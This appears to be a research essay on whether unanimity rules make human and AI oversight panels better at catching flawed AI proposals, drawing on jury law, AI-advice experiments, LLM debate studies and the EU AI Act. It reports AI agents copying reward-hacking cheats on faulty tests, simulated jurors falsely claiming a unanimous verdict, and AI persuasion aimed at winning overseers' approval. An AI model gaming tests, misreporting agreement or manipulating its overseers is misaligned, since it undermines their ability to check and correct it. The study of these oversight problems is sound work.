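A Louisiana jury convicted Evangelisto Ramos of murder by ten votes to two, and he received a life sentence without parole. In *Ramos v. Louisiana* (2020), the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the Constitution requires a unanimous verdict to convict someone of a serious crime in a state court, a requirement that already applied in federal courts.

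Justice Gorsuch argued mainly that when the country adopted the Sixth Amendment, which guarantees a jury trial, people understood a jury's verdict to mean a unanimous one. He also stressed that Louisiana had introduced its rule in 1898 at a convention that openly aimed to secure white supremacy. He noted research suggesting that unanimity makes deliberation more thorough, but held that judges should not weigh the benefits and drawbacks of a right that the Constitution had already settled.

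Justice Alito, writing for the dissenters, objected that Louisiana and Oregon had relied on the Court's 1972 decisions in thousands of trials and might now have to repeat many of them. He thought the rule's origins did not decide whether it was constitutional, since lawmakers elsewhere, including in Britain, had accepted non-unanimous verdicts for reasons unrelated to race.

The ruling therefore did not settle whether unanimity makes verdicts more accurate. Opponents of the old rule had argued that the juries behind 735 non-unanimous convictions in the Louisiana data would have hung if the law had required all twelve votes. Davenport and Winet doubt this, because they expect that jurors would still have wanted to reach a decision and that many of these juries would have reached twelve votes. The survey by Waters and Hans also suggests that many of the dissenters would have given way. But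 some would not have, and a few might have changed the majority's mind once it had to listen to them.

Comparing Louisiana's verdicts before and after 2020 would not easily answer the question. The state already required unanimity for crimes committed from 2019 onward, and the pandemic was interrupting jury trials when the Court ruled. Prosecutors who need twelve votes may also offer better plea bargains in weak cases, which would change the mix of cases that reach juries.

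Critics had long argued that unanimity is partly an illusion. Leib (2006), in *The Problem of Hung Juries*, wrote that jurors hide their real views, or agree to convict on a lesser charge than first-degree murder to satisfy a holdout. He added that if one jury hangs and a second convicts unanimously, as few as 13 of the 24 jurors may have favored conviction. A company that takes a rejected proposal to new reviewers until five agree has the same problem, and should count the earlier refusals.

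Leib would let a large majority convict and a simple majority acquit, which would almost abolish hung juries. To keep the majority from ending the discussion at once, he would have courts refuse any verdict in the first few hours. He would also put dissents on record, since he thinks an open dissent is better than a false consensus. Colb doubts that a majority will listen if it doesn't have to. She served on a New York grand jury, which needed only 12 of 23 votes to bring charges, and found that the majority lost interest in the doubters once it had those votes. A majority like that could still ignore the doubters during a minimum discussion time.

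In Australia, the NSW Law Reform Commission's *Majority Verdicts* (2005) recommended that New South Wales keep requiring unanimous verdicts and study how to help jurors understand and discuss their cases. But the next year the state's parliament allowed juries to return eleven-to-one verdicts after long deliberation.

### Verdicts without a record of guilt

None of these studies could check a verdict against the truth. DNA evidence occasionally proves that a jury convicted the wrong person, but most cases have no DNA to test, and a wrongful acquittal is even harder to discover. Nobody knows how many of Louisiana's 735 non-unanimous convictions were mistaken, or whether the 108 jurors who voted to convict against their own inclination were wrong to do so. If most of the 108 were judging guilty defendants, the pressure to agree corrected more errors than it caused, but the records would look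 the same if most of those defendants were innocent.

We can learn a little about how often juries err by comparing them with judges. Diamond and colleagues note that judges agreed with civil juries in 78% of some 4,000 trials that Kalven and Zeisel studied. If each trial had one right answer about which side should win, either the judge or the jury was wrong in the other 22%, so their average error rate was at least 11%. The comparison doesn't show which of them erred more often. It also sets no upper limit on their error rate, because a judge and jury who hear the same misleading witness can reach the same wrong verdict.

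Overseers are better placed than courts in this respect. If the five engineers approve a faulty module, the fault may eventually show up in the payments, and the company can check who had doubted it. It learns much less about the changes they refuse, unless it tests some of those separately. If the company recorded each engineer's private opinion alongside the final vote, it could find out over time how often the engineers who gave way had been right.

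## Experiments with people advised by AI

Courts rarely learn whether a jury was right, but researchers who give people AI advice in an experiment know which advice is wrong. They can measure whether several people catch an AI system's mistakes better than one person. The results so far depend heavily on whether those people judge separately or talk until they agree.

### Doctors who voted separately

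In *Majority Voting of Doctors Improves Appropriateness of AI Reliance in Pathology* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2024), 32 pathologists and trainees looked for dividing cells in 48 images of brain tumors, first unaided. About three months later, they searched the same images with an AI system that marked the cells it classed as dividing.

Comparing the two rounds gives two measures. *Relative AI reliance* is how often doctors switched to the AI's answer when they had been wrong alone and the AI was right. *Relative self-reliance* is how often they kept their own answer when they had been right alone and the AI was wrong. The researchers then drew random groups of three doctors and counted a cell as dividing if at least two had marked it. Pooling the votes this way raised relative AI reliance from 0.78 to 0.85 and relative self-reliance from 0.74 to 0.96.

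The two figures cover different sets of cases, so the second is weaker evidence than it seems that three doctors hardly ever follow an AI into a mistake. A group's starting point is the majority's unaided answer, so the 0.96 covers only cells that most of the group had judged correctly without help, and these were probably easier. Neither measure counts the cases in which the doctors and the AI made the same mistake from the start, which are the errors overseers have most reason to fear.

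Overall accuracy improved less. For groups of three, the share of marked cells that were actually dividing rose from 82% to 90%, and the share of dividing cells they found rose from 82% to 84%. Neither change was statistically significant, although the first was significant in groups of five or more. If each doctor had found 82% of the dividing cells independently, a majority of three would have found 91%, so the doctors must have tended to miss the same cells. The AI alone found dividing cells as well as the groups of three did and wrongly marked fewer cells.

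The doctors never spoke to one another. Gu and colleagues combined their votes by computer afterward and tested only a majority threshold. By simple arithmetic, requiring all three doctors to mark a cell would have led the groups to raise fewer false alarms and miss more dividing cells. But the study cannot show how doctors would vote if they knew that one refusal would decide the outcome, or how they would treat a colleague who refused.

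### Groups that had to agree

*Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) studied groups whose members did talk to each other. Participants read profiles of real defendants and predicted whether each would reoffend within two years. They also saw a prediction from COMPAS, a commercial risk-scoring program that several American states have used. Ninety-three people worked alone. Another 233 worked in 92 groups of two or three, discussed each case in a chat room, and could not move on until every member had chosen the same prediction.

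| | Individuals | Groups |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right decisions | 55.3% | 57.8% |
| Followed the AI when it was right | 63% | 76% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 53% | 68% |
| Confidence in right decisions that went against the AI (1 to 5) | 3.81 | 4.09 |

The difference in overall accuracy could easily be due to chance, but the other three differences were statistically significant. Groups followed the AI more often whether it was right or wrong, and since it was right only 57% of the time, the gains and losses nearly canceled out.

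The groups followed wrong recommendations 68% of the time, more than pooling individual opinions would produce. If three people each follow a wrong recommendation 53% of the time, independently, a majority of them will follow it only about 55% of the time, so the discussion itself probably moved people toward the AI.

In the chat logs, many groups began by discussing the AI's prediction, and some members cited it to support their own view. Others used it to break a tie. When one group of three was stuck, a member proposed that they "just go with the machine". A colleague who had leaned toward one answer replied that they weren't sure and would go with what the others thought, and all three then counted as agreeing.

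These groups needed a tiebreaker because, unlike the five engineers, they had no default outcome if they disagreed. The engineers would have the same problem if a company told them to keep talking until they all agreed one way or the other.

The participants were also anonymous online workers with little relevant knowledge. In a pilot study, similar people got only 47.5% of these cases right without help. Participants in the main study saw the AI's prediction before forming their own view, which may have anchored the discussion. In 13 of the groups, members had shown opposing views in an earlier test about how race or the seriousness of the charge affects the risk of reoffending. These groups followed the AI less often (60% of the time, versus 75% for the rest) but were not noticeably more accurate. Chiang and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from so few groups.

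### Answering before seeing the advice

People who know their subject and commit to an answer first may be harder to mislead. For *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran trivia tournaments for 23 experienced quiz players in teams of up to three. On questions where teams could confer, each team agreed on an answer, saw the answers, confidence scores and explanations of two AI systems, and then gave a final answer. The teams dropped a right answer for an AI's wrong one in only 1.7% of cases. This figure isn't comparable with the 68% above, which includes wrong predictions the groups might have made without AI.

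The quiz teams had more trouble when an AI shared their mistake. When a team started with a wrong answer and one of the two AI systems repeated it, the team failed to adopt the other system's correct answer 64.5% of the time. Stronger teams were particularly prone to this. An AI system that agrees with a mistaken group may therefore do more harm than one that contradicts a correct group, because nobody sees a reason to recheck the answer.

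The AI systems' confidence scores were almost useless for deciding who was right when people and AI disagreed. Explanations that cited specific clues in the question helped more, and made teams 12% more likely to abandon a wrong answer. In 5.5% of cases, a team reached a right answer that neither the players nor the AI systems had given at first. A vote on the initial answers could not have produced these, so they are some evidence for the value of discussion.

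Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, made people's judgments more independent by not showing them the AI's advice. One person and an AI system judge a case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, also unaided, breaks the tie. The researchers simulated this procedure with 10 existing datasets on subjects such as skin cancer, deepfakes and online reviews, and compared the results with the decisions of people who had seen the AI's advice.

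The procedure was more accurate by about 4.5 percentage points on average. Its accuracy was 10.4 points higher when the AI was right and 11.9 points lower when the AI was wrong, and the average was positive because the AI was right 77% of the time. People who saw advice that contradicted them usually kept their own answer, which protected them from bad advice but also made them reject good advice.

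A company that mainly fears wrongful approvals should worry about the 11.9 points, because the procedure lets a wrong recommendation through if *either* of the two people agrees with it. This is close to the opposite of a unanimity rule. If each person independently judges recommendations correctly 80% of the time, 36% of bad recommendations get through. Requiring both people to agree with the AI would let through only 4% of bad recommendations, but it would also refuse 36% of good ones. Berger and colleagues did not test this stricter rule, though it could be tested with their data on unaided judgments.

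### An AI that argues against the advice

Another remedy is to add a critic. *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which 350 people, in 120 groups, again predicted whether defendants would reoffend. This time they made private predictions before seeing the AI's, and each group decided by majority. In some groups, the language model GPT-3.5 played devil's advocate. It challenged either the AI's recommendation or the group's majority opinion, and it either raised three critical points at the start or replied to members throughout the discussion.

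Only one version of the advocate, which challenged the AI's recommendation throughout the discussion, made groups significantly more accurate than groups without an advocate. The effect was small and could be due to chance, since its p-value was 0.047 and it was one of four such comparisons. No version significantly reduced how often groups followed wrong recommendations. The researchers had deliberately trained the advising AI without data on Black defendants with few earlier offenses, and it was right about only 37.5% of the people in that category whom the groups assessed. The advocate helped mainly in the other cases, which were of kinds the AI's training data covered.

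The same groups discussed the cases at greater length but rated their performance lowest, at 4.1 on a five-point scale, compared with 4.4 for groups whose advocate spoke only at the start. They also thought less of the information their teammates provided. Constant argument may improve a decision while making people feel that it went badly, so a company that chose its procedure based on what its engineers liked might drop the most useful one.

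An AI devil's advocate could also support a lone doubter, as an ally did in Asch's conformity experiments. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) studied such an advocate in groups whose members had unequal power. One junior member felt less isolated with it there, saying, "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion". Another saw little point in the extra effort if the outcome would be the same.

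*Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) compared two ways of helping a low-ranking member who disagreed with a higher-ranking majority. In one, the AI produced its own counterarguments. In the other, the dissenter could also send arguments privately to the AI, which paraphrased them for the group. The AI's own counterarguments broadened the discussion and improved the atmosphere, but passing on the dissenter's arguments often left participants less satisfied and less comfortable speaking up. In a small group, colleagues can probably guess whose opinion the AI is repeating, and the dissenter may dislike seeing others argue with a paraphrase.

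The instructions in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) give the advocate a narrower job. When a group is choosing among job applicants, the model identifies the current favorite, picks a rival and presents the factual case for that rival in no more than 75 words. It must not invent facts or judge which facts matter most. This could help with a hidden profile, but less with a flaw that no engineer knows about. If the same model both recommends the new module and criticizes it, its criticism may well omit the same things as its recommendation.

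### Advice from several AI systems

A company might instead ask several AI systems for advice. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) gave people advice from one, three or five AI advisers. The tasks were to predict whether somebody earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend, and whether a speed dater would want to see a partner again. Each adviser was a simple statistical model that was right 70% of the time, and a language model wrote its explanations. Participants answered alone, saw the advice and then answered again.

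Three advisers were better than one on two of the tasks. Average accuracy rose from 70.6% to 73.7% on the income task, and median accuracy rose from about 64% to 68% on the dating task. The number of advisers made no significant difference on the reoffending task. Five advisers were no better than three on any task.

Agreement within the panel mattered more than its size. This table covers people whose first answer conflicted with the majority of a three-member panel, and gives the percentage who changed their answer:

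| Task | Gave up a right answer: panel unanimous | Gave up a right answer: panel split | Gave up a wrong answer: panel unanimous | Gave up a wrong answer: panel split |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income | 79% | 40% | 90% | 46% |
| Reoffending | 58% | 25% | 54% | 31% |
| Dating | 68% | 35% | 59% | 37% |

A single dissenting adviser roughly halved the share of people who gave up a right answer. It also made people slower to correct their own mistakes. With five advisers, one dissenter again made people switch answers less often on the reoffending and dating tasks, and a three-to-two split left people no more accurate than before they saw the advice. Confidence rose after unanimous advice and fell after a two-to-one split.

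Participants reported little pressure from the AI, with average ratings between 1.1 and 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 6. Some said they took agreement among the advisers as a sign of correctness, though advisers can share errors. An overseer who changes her mind for this reason will sincerely report that nobody pressured her.

Tsuchiya and Baba studied individuals, but their figures suggest what might happen in a group. Suppose all five engineers start with the right answer and three AI advisers unanimously recommend the wrong one. If each engineer switches to the advisers' answer as often as people did on the income task, and independently of the others, all five will switch 31% of the time. If one adviser dissents, that falls to 1%. So a company that uses several AI systems should show its engineers where the systems disagree, rather than a single agreed recommendation.

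### How well AI systems persuade

*On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4*, by Francesco Salvi and colleagues (2025), tested an AI system that was trying to win debates, unlike the advisers in these experiments. In the study, 900 people debated either a person or GPT-4 online. When GPT-4 had basic facts about its opponents, such as their age and political affiliation, it was more persuasive than a human debater in 64% of the cases where the two differed in persuasiveness. Without those facts, it was about as persuasive as the human debaters.

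Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in the UK. The most persuasive setup moved opinions by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, and by about 26 points among people who initially disagreed. Using personal information about the listener made models only slightly more persuasive. Models persuaded best when they filled the conversation with factual claims, and the methods that made them more persuasive tended to make those claims less accurate.

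People shift less on views they hold firmly. *Persuading Voters Using Human–AI Dialogues* (Hause Lin and colleagues, 2025) found that a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points toward her on a 100-point scale. In Canadian and Polish elections, the shifts were closer to 10 points.

Shifts in opinion of this kind are weak evidence of how a vote that must be unanimous would turn out. An engineer who rates her support for the new module at 20 out of 100 and then moves up 26 points is still against it. The persuader has to win over the most resistant member, and an average over thousands of strangers doesn't measure how often that would happen.

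In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025), Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues paid people for correct answers to a quiz while either a paid human or the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for a particular answer. People chose a wrong answer about 46% of the time when Claude argued for it and 35% of the time when a human did.

Suppose that an AI system could persuade each of the five engineers to accept a bad proposal 46% of the time. If their responses were independent, it would persuade a majority 43% of the time and all five only 2% of the time. But if their responses had the latent correlation of 0.5 used earlier, because one argument tends to work on all of them or on none, it would persuade a majority 45% of the time and all five about 14% of the time. Requiring unanimity would still help a great deal, though much less than if the responses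 were independent. Neither calculation includes the effect of four persuaded engineers trying to persuade the fifth.

Expert teams differ from these participants in ways that could push the figure up or down. Engineers can rerun a test, unlike people answering a quiz. They also know enough to notice when a claim is wrong, and the quiz teams that Gor and colleagues studied seldom gave up a right answer. However, a model can make dozens of technical claims faster than five people can check them. The AI system that maintains the company's software has also worked with these engineers for months. It may have a record of which arguments each of them accepted, and they may have grown used to its being right. Most of the persuasion experiments lasted minutes, involved strangers and used models less capable than newer ones.

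### Statements that everyone can endorse

AI systems can also bring a group together without favoring one side. *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation*, by Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues (2024), describes an AI mediator for small groups discussing British political questions. Each member privately writes an opinion. A language model drafts several group statements, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. The system uses these rankings to simulate an election and picks the winning statement. The members then criticize it, and the language model revises it.

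Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups were less divided afterward. The revised statements also gave weight to the minority's criticisms, so the majority did not simply dictate the text. Participants wrote their opinions privately, which gave everyone an equal chance to contribute.

However, the political questions had no agreed right answers, so the experiment could measure agreement but not accuracy. The mediator also could not check facts. If all five engineers have misunderstood a test result, this kind of mediator will write a clear and fair statement that repeats their error.

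A unanimity rule makes this more of a problem. An engineer who would vote against the switch might endorse a statement that the new module is promising and should go ahead with suitable monitoring, because the statement mentions her concern. Her vote then counts toward approval even though nobody has investigated the flaw that worried her. Predicting which wording each member will accept is also what a persuader needs to do to win a unanimous vote. The company could have the mediator record the engineers' remaining disagreements and the test that would settle each one, without changing the proposal.

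### The comparison that is missing

No experiment appears to have compared a unanimity rule with majority rule in human groups advised by AI. Chiang and colleagues (2023) listed the choice between majority rule and consensus as a subject for future research. Their first experiment required consensus and their second used majority rule, but comparing the two would not isolate the effect of the rule, because the experiments also used different AI models and only the second had people record their own predictions before seeing the AI's.

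An experiment could build on the earlier suggestion of planting known flaws in an AI system's proposals. Each group of five working engineers would review 16 proposals, half of them flawed, and an AI system would recommend all 16. Researchers would randomly assign a third of the groups to require three votes for approval, a third to require four and a third to require all five. A proposal with too few votes would be refused. Within each third, half of the groups would get an AI system told to explain each proposal honestly, and the other half would get one told to win approval.

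Each engineer would record a private judgment before seeing the AI's recommendation, after reading it, and after the discussion, and would then vote openly. Comparing the first two judgments would show how far the AI had moved each person before anyone spoke. An engineer who still privately thought a proposal was bad after the discussion, but voted for it, would have given in without being convinced. The researchers could also apply all three rules to the judgments made before the discussion, to separate the effect of counting votes differently from the rule's effect on how people talk and vote. Because writing down a judgment may itself make people more independent, some groups should skip the private judgments.

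The experiment would have to be large. If groups approved 15% of flawed proposals under majority rule and 7% under unanimity, researchers would need about 240 decisions on flawed proposals under each rule to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With eight flawed proposals per group, each rule would require 30 groups, or 150 engineers. Testing each rule separately with both kinds of AI system would take 900 engineers, and somewhat more in practice because decisions by the same group tend to be similar.

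Engineers who find flaws in half of the proposals will also be more alert than they would be at work, where most proposals may be fine. If only one proposal in twenty had a flaw, each group would need to review 160 proposals to see eight flawed ones. A company whose engineers already review an AI system's proposals could collect this many reviews over several months by occasionally planting a flaw in a proposal, as long as it removed the flaw before anyone acted on the approval.

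## Panels of AI models that must agree

Researchers can test a voting rule on AI models far more cheaply than on engineers. They can give the same case to hundreds of panels, change only the rule, and choose cases whose right answers they know.

These panels are indirect evidence about people. A model has no manager or bonus, and many panels consist of copies of one model, which Li and Hai found tend to repeat one another's mistakes. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) reports that simulated jurors resemble human ones in some ways, such as clinging to early impressions. But language models learn from text that includes jury research and courtroom dramas, so they may just be imitating that text. The evidence is more direct for a company that wants AI models on its approving panel.

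### Database queries that every model had to accept

In *Vibe Coding on Trial*, Ullah and Serwadda (2026) tested a unanimity rule on computer code. They had each of 15 openly available models turn 82 plain-English requests about an online shop into database queries, and kept the six best models as judges. Those six had written 492 queries in total. A query counted as correct only if it returned the same results as a human-written one on ten databases.

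Each judge saw the request, the layout of the database and the query, and called the query correct or incorrect without hearing from the other judges. A panel accepted a query only if every member called it correct. Ullah and Serwadda tried all 63 panels that six models can form, and scored each one with a statistic called Youden's J:

J = share of right queries accepted − share of wrong queries accepted

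A perfect panel scores 1, and a panel that accepts everything or refuses everything scores 0. The best single judges scored just under 0.4. Some judges accepted nearly every right query but also more than 60% of the wrong ones. The best panels of two or three did slightly better, accepting almost all of the right queries and a little under 60% of the wrong ones. Panels of four or five accepted few wrong queries, but each added judge also vetoed some right ones, so their scores leveled off.

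J gives the two shares equal weight, so two panels can have the same J even when one suits a cautious company better. Suppose one panel accepts 98% of right queries and 58% of wrong ones, and another accepts 55% and 15%. Both have a J of 0.4. But the first panel is only 1.7 times as likely to accept a right query as a wrong one, while the second is 3.7 times as likely. A company that loses more overall from wrongful approvals than from wrongful rejections (κ above 1) should prefer the second panel.

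The choice of models mattered as well as their number. Panels that included the two strongest models, both from OpenAI's gpt-oss family, were often among the best of their size, and adding a weak judge tended to lower the score. One weaker model, CodeLlama, scored about zero when judging its own queries, while the larger gpt-oss model scored above 0.8 on the same queries. Scores for a strong model's queries are less certain because strong models wrote few wrong queries.

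Ullah and Serwadda chose unanimity because a wrong query can corrupt a company's figures without anyone noticing, while a rejected one goes to a person for review. They did not test majority rule, so their results show what is lost with each added veto but not whether a panel that tolerated one dissent would have done better.

### An AI jury that rarely reached a verdict

*12 Angry AI Agents* (Ersoz, 2026) had models argue before voting, in a restaging of the film *12 Angry Men*, in which one juror who doubts a murder charge persuades the other eleven to acquit. Twelve copies of one model played the jurors, each with a character description and, in most runs, an assigned first vote. They voted every 12 turns, and the jury hung if three votes in a row brought no change.

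Ersoz ran each version three times with GPT-4o and three times with Llama 4 Scout, an openly available model. This table gives the average number of vote changes per run:

| Model | Assigned first votes | Assigned votes and a request to keep an open mind | No assigned votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2.0 | 6.0 | 3.3 |

Seventeen of the 18 juries hung, and the other, a Llama jury without assigned votes, acquitted. In every run the dissenter repeatedly raised the doubts from the film, but the other jurors seldom changed their positions. A human jury that starts at eleven to one will probably convict because the dissenter gives way, whereas in these runs hardly any juror on either side gave way.

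Ersoz suspects that GPT-4o is rigid because OpenAI trained it more heavily on human ratings of its answers. Comparing two models cannot establish this, since they differ in many other ways and OpenAI has not published the details. The models may also have just been following instructions, and a model that plays a stubborn character well would not necessarily be stubborn as a judge. One character description calls the juror absolutely certain of the defendant's guilt, and removing the assigned votes left such descriptions largely in place.

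Some Llama jurors announced a unanimous verdict that the jury had not reached. A company should therefore count each panel member's vote separately and never rely on a claim that the group agrees.

### Whether an overseer should be hard to persuade

Ersoz treats rigidity as a failure, but it could be useful in an overseer. If a split vote means refusal, a persuader who wins over eleven of twelve members still fails when the twelfth refuses to change its vote. But a rigid member may ignore good arguments as well as bad ones.

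Suppose the five engineers vote independently, each judging 80% of proposals correctly, and then talk whenever exactly one of them objects. The results depend on when the objector gives way:

| The lone objector | Bad proposals approved | Good proposals approved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never gives way | 0.03% | 33% |
| Gives way half the time, whatever the proposal | 0.35% | 53% |
| Gives way on 80% of good proposals and 10% of bad ones | 0.10% | 66% |

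The discerning objector does better on both counts than the one who yields at random. A company should therefore measure how much more readily an overseer yields to a sound argument than to an unsound one. Ersoz's murder case cannot be used to measure this because it has no established correct verdict.

Models can also deadlock without holding firm views. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of 4 to 16 copies of a small model to agree on a number, with no reason to prefer one number to another. Only 41.6% of 600 runs ended in a valid agreement, and larger groups did worse. With the better of the two models tested, just mentioning that saboteurs might be present cut the success rate from 75% to 59%.

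When Berdoz and colleagues added real saboteurs, the groups mostly stalled and rarely agreed on an invalid number. Stalling is the safer way to fail only if whatever happens by default when the group doesn't agree is safe.

### Voting and consensus in AI debates

In a multi-agent debate, several models exchange answers and reasons before settling on a group answer. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), a survey of such systems, found that about a fifth of designs have the models talk until they all agree.

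*Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) compared seven rules for ending a debate among three copies of Llama 3. Under the three consensus rules, the copies revised an answer until a majority, a supermajority or all of them agreed. Under the four voting rules, they talked for three rounds and then voted on their separate answers.

Requiring all three copies to agree made little difference compared with requiring a majority. On six sets of questions, with a small and a large version of the model, the average scores differed by at most 2.3 points, and neither rule consistently scored higher. The copies may have agreed too readily for the rule to matter. On one set of questions, 60% of the debates that required unanimity ended in the first round.

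Voting beat consensus by an average of 13.2 points on reasoning questions, while consensus was 2.8 points better on knowledge questions. Much of the gap on reasoning came from a set of murder mysteries, where the small model had trouble following the instructions under consensus. With the large model, the gap on that set disappeared. Voting kept its lead on a reading test, but the small model did better under consensus on questions that the passage didn't answer, especially when all three copies had to agree. Requiring unanimity seems to have made the group more likely to say that it had no answer, much as it makes overseers more likely to refuse.

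Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *L-MAD*, ran a similar comparison on 264 questions about whether a Japanese statute supports a given statement. Their consensus rule sought unanimity but accepted two-thirds if time ran out. The percentages of right answers were:

| Model | One copy alone | Consensus | Voting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-32B | 89.2 | 88.6 | 85.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 80.9 | 88.5 | 84.8 |
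| Qwen3-8B | 81.6 | 87.2 | 89.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.9 | 64.5 | 68.5 |

Consensus worked better for the two larger models, and voting worked better for the two smaller ones. Nguyen and colleagues think that weaker models accept the first plausible answer when they have to agree, while stronger ones correct each other. Debate did not help the best model and made the weakest one worse.

In both studies, accuracy tended to fall as discussion went on. Kaesberg and colleagues raised accuracy by about 3 points on one set of questions by having every copy draft an answer before seeing the others'. When they also limited what the copies could tell one another, accuracy rose by about 7 points. These gains support asking the engineers to write down their views before they meet.

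### One wrong member

Agents that answer questions can change their minds far more readily than Ersoz's jurors. In *SLMJury* (2026), three copies of a small model debated whenever their first verdicts differed. In 35% to 40% of those cases, the mistaken copies persuaded the correct one to change its verdict. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) grouped GPT-4o-mini with two copies of a weaker model to answer general-knowledge questions. Their majority vote was right 65.8% of the time before debate and 58.8% after it.

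Correct majorities are much more stable. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) found that agents that began in a correct majority ended with the right answer more than 97% of the time, so a debate's value depended largely on whether it could overturn a wrong consensus.

In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) studied how one misinformed agent sways a group by giving one of three agents a false passage about the question, without telling it to deceive anyone. On moral questions, voting was 6 to 13 points more accurate than consensus, mainly because their consensus rule took the last speaker's answer as the group's, and the last speaker was sometimes the misinformed agent.

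The misinformed agent had more influence because it disagreed more often and sometimes spoke last. When it disagreed with another agent, the other agent adopted its answer no more often than it adopted any other dissenter's. Changing the speaking order would remove the advantage of speaking last.

When all three agents had read the false passage, the group was 16 to 45 points less accurate than a single agent that had not read it. A one-sentence warning that the extra information might be unreliable recovered up to 28 points when the agents decided by consensus. Adding an agent that listed unsupported claims just before the vote did not help, apparently because the others had already stated their answers.

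### Cheating that spreads through a shared record

Agents can also influence one another without discussion. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments in which AI agents received programming problems with one faulty test that correct code would fail. Agents were told not to write code just to satisfy a test and to report any problem they couldn't solve. Many agents could see a record of their teammates' work.

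In one experiment, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In networks of 256 agents where no work was labeled, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Models differed greatly, however. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

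In one experiment, rejecting cheats was not enough to stop them from spreading. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record still cheated, even though they were the same model as the reviewer. A model may copy a cheat while doing a task even if it would reject that cheat as a reviewer. This is a reason to keep overseers separate from the people or systems doing the work.

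Warnings worked best early. After an honest agent posted one, 20% of agents cheated if the record did not label the cheat, compared with 82% if the record had already marked it as accepted. A second warning also helped. In a test without labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody objected, 12 did after one warning, and 2 did after two.

A panel that consults its own past approvals could run a similar risk, although Vaid's agents did not vote on proposals. One mistaken approval may become a precedent, and an overseer that objects the next time will have to argue against that precedent as well as the other overseers.

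### Naming someone to check the whole

A unanimity rule makes every member responsible for the decision, so each may assume that another has done the checking. Psychologists call this *diffusion of responsibility*. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) measured it by comparing a single AI agent with a team of nine (a manager and eight programmers), all running on the same model.

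One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep costs low, but it could not do both. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the gap between the teams and the single agent was only 3 points for the same model, the smallest of the five models tested. A company therefore can't infer how a team of copies of a model will behave on one task from how the model behaves when working alone or on another task.

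On the sepsis task, teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program, to notice that it harmed patients, and to try to fix it. These differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap on that task, but they explained the gap on the news task less well.

Srinivasan and colleagues tested several remedies that resemble a unanimity rule, but these did not reliably help. One required a reviewer to approve each part of the program, and in some versions reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. Another told every programmer to take personal responsibility for safety. A group chat helped somewhat with two models on the sepsis task, but not consistently. The most reliable remedy combined a written statement of the safety requirements with a named safety lead who could change any part of the program.

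The study used only Claude models, and none of the teams voted on whether to release their program. Still, five approvals of separate parts don't replace a test of the whole system. Before the vote, the company could assign one engineer to test the new fraud-screening module with the rest of the payment system and give her the authority to fix or delay it.

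## Approval rules already in law and use

European law will soon require two people to confirm the output of one kind of AI system before anyone acts on it. Hospitals, armed forces and AI companies also have rules about who must agree before something risky goes ahead. None of these rules exactly matches the engineers' rule, but breast screening has good records of what happened when the people and the AI system disagreed.

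### Two people to confirm an identification

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act sets the general standard for human oversight, and its fifth paragraph covers remote biometric identification. Recital 17 defines this as identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing features such as their faces with a database. Unlocking a phone with its owner's face doesn't count, because the phone only checks that someone is who they claim to be.

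The current fifth paragraph of the European Commission's *Article 14* would apply, for example, to a stadium that has legal permission to compare visitors' faces with photos of banned fans. If its system reports a match, the stadium may not act on it until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it.

If the stadium asks exactly two guards, the rule requires unanimity, and either guard can stop the match from having any effect. If it asks three guards and two confirm the match, the wording seems to be satisfied even though the third refused. The rule then requires only two confirmations, and the stadium could avoid most of the rule's protection by asking guards until two said yes.

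The word "separately" rules out two guards looking at one screen and agreeing together, but it leaves unclear whether the second guard may know the first one's answer. Recital 73 of the Act allows both people to come from the same organization, and one of them may be the system's operator. It adds that an automatic log of their separate checks could be sufficient, although a log that proves two people pressed a button does not prove that both of them looked.

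Two careful guards could still make the same mistake. The system searches the database for the face most like the visitor's, so a false match is likely to be a lookalike, and both guards compare the same two photos. If each guard wrongly confirms 20% of false matches, both will confirm 4% of them when their errors are independent, and about 9% when their judgments have the latent correlation of 0.5 used earlier.

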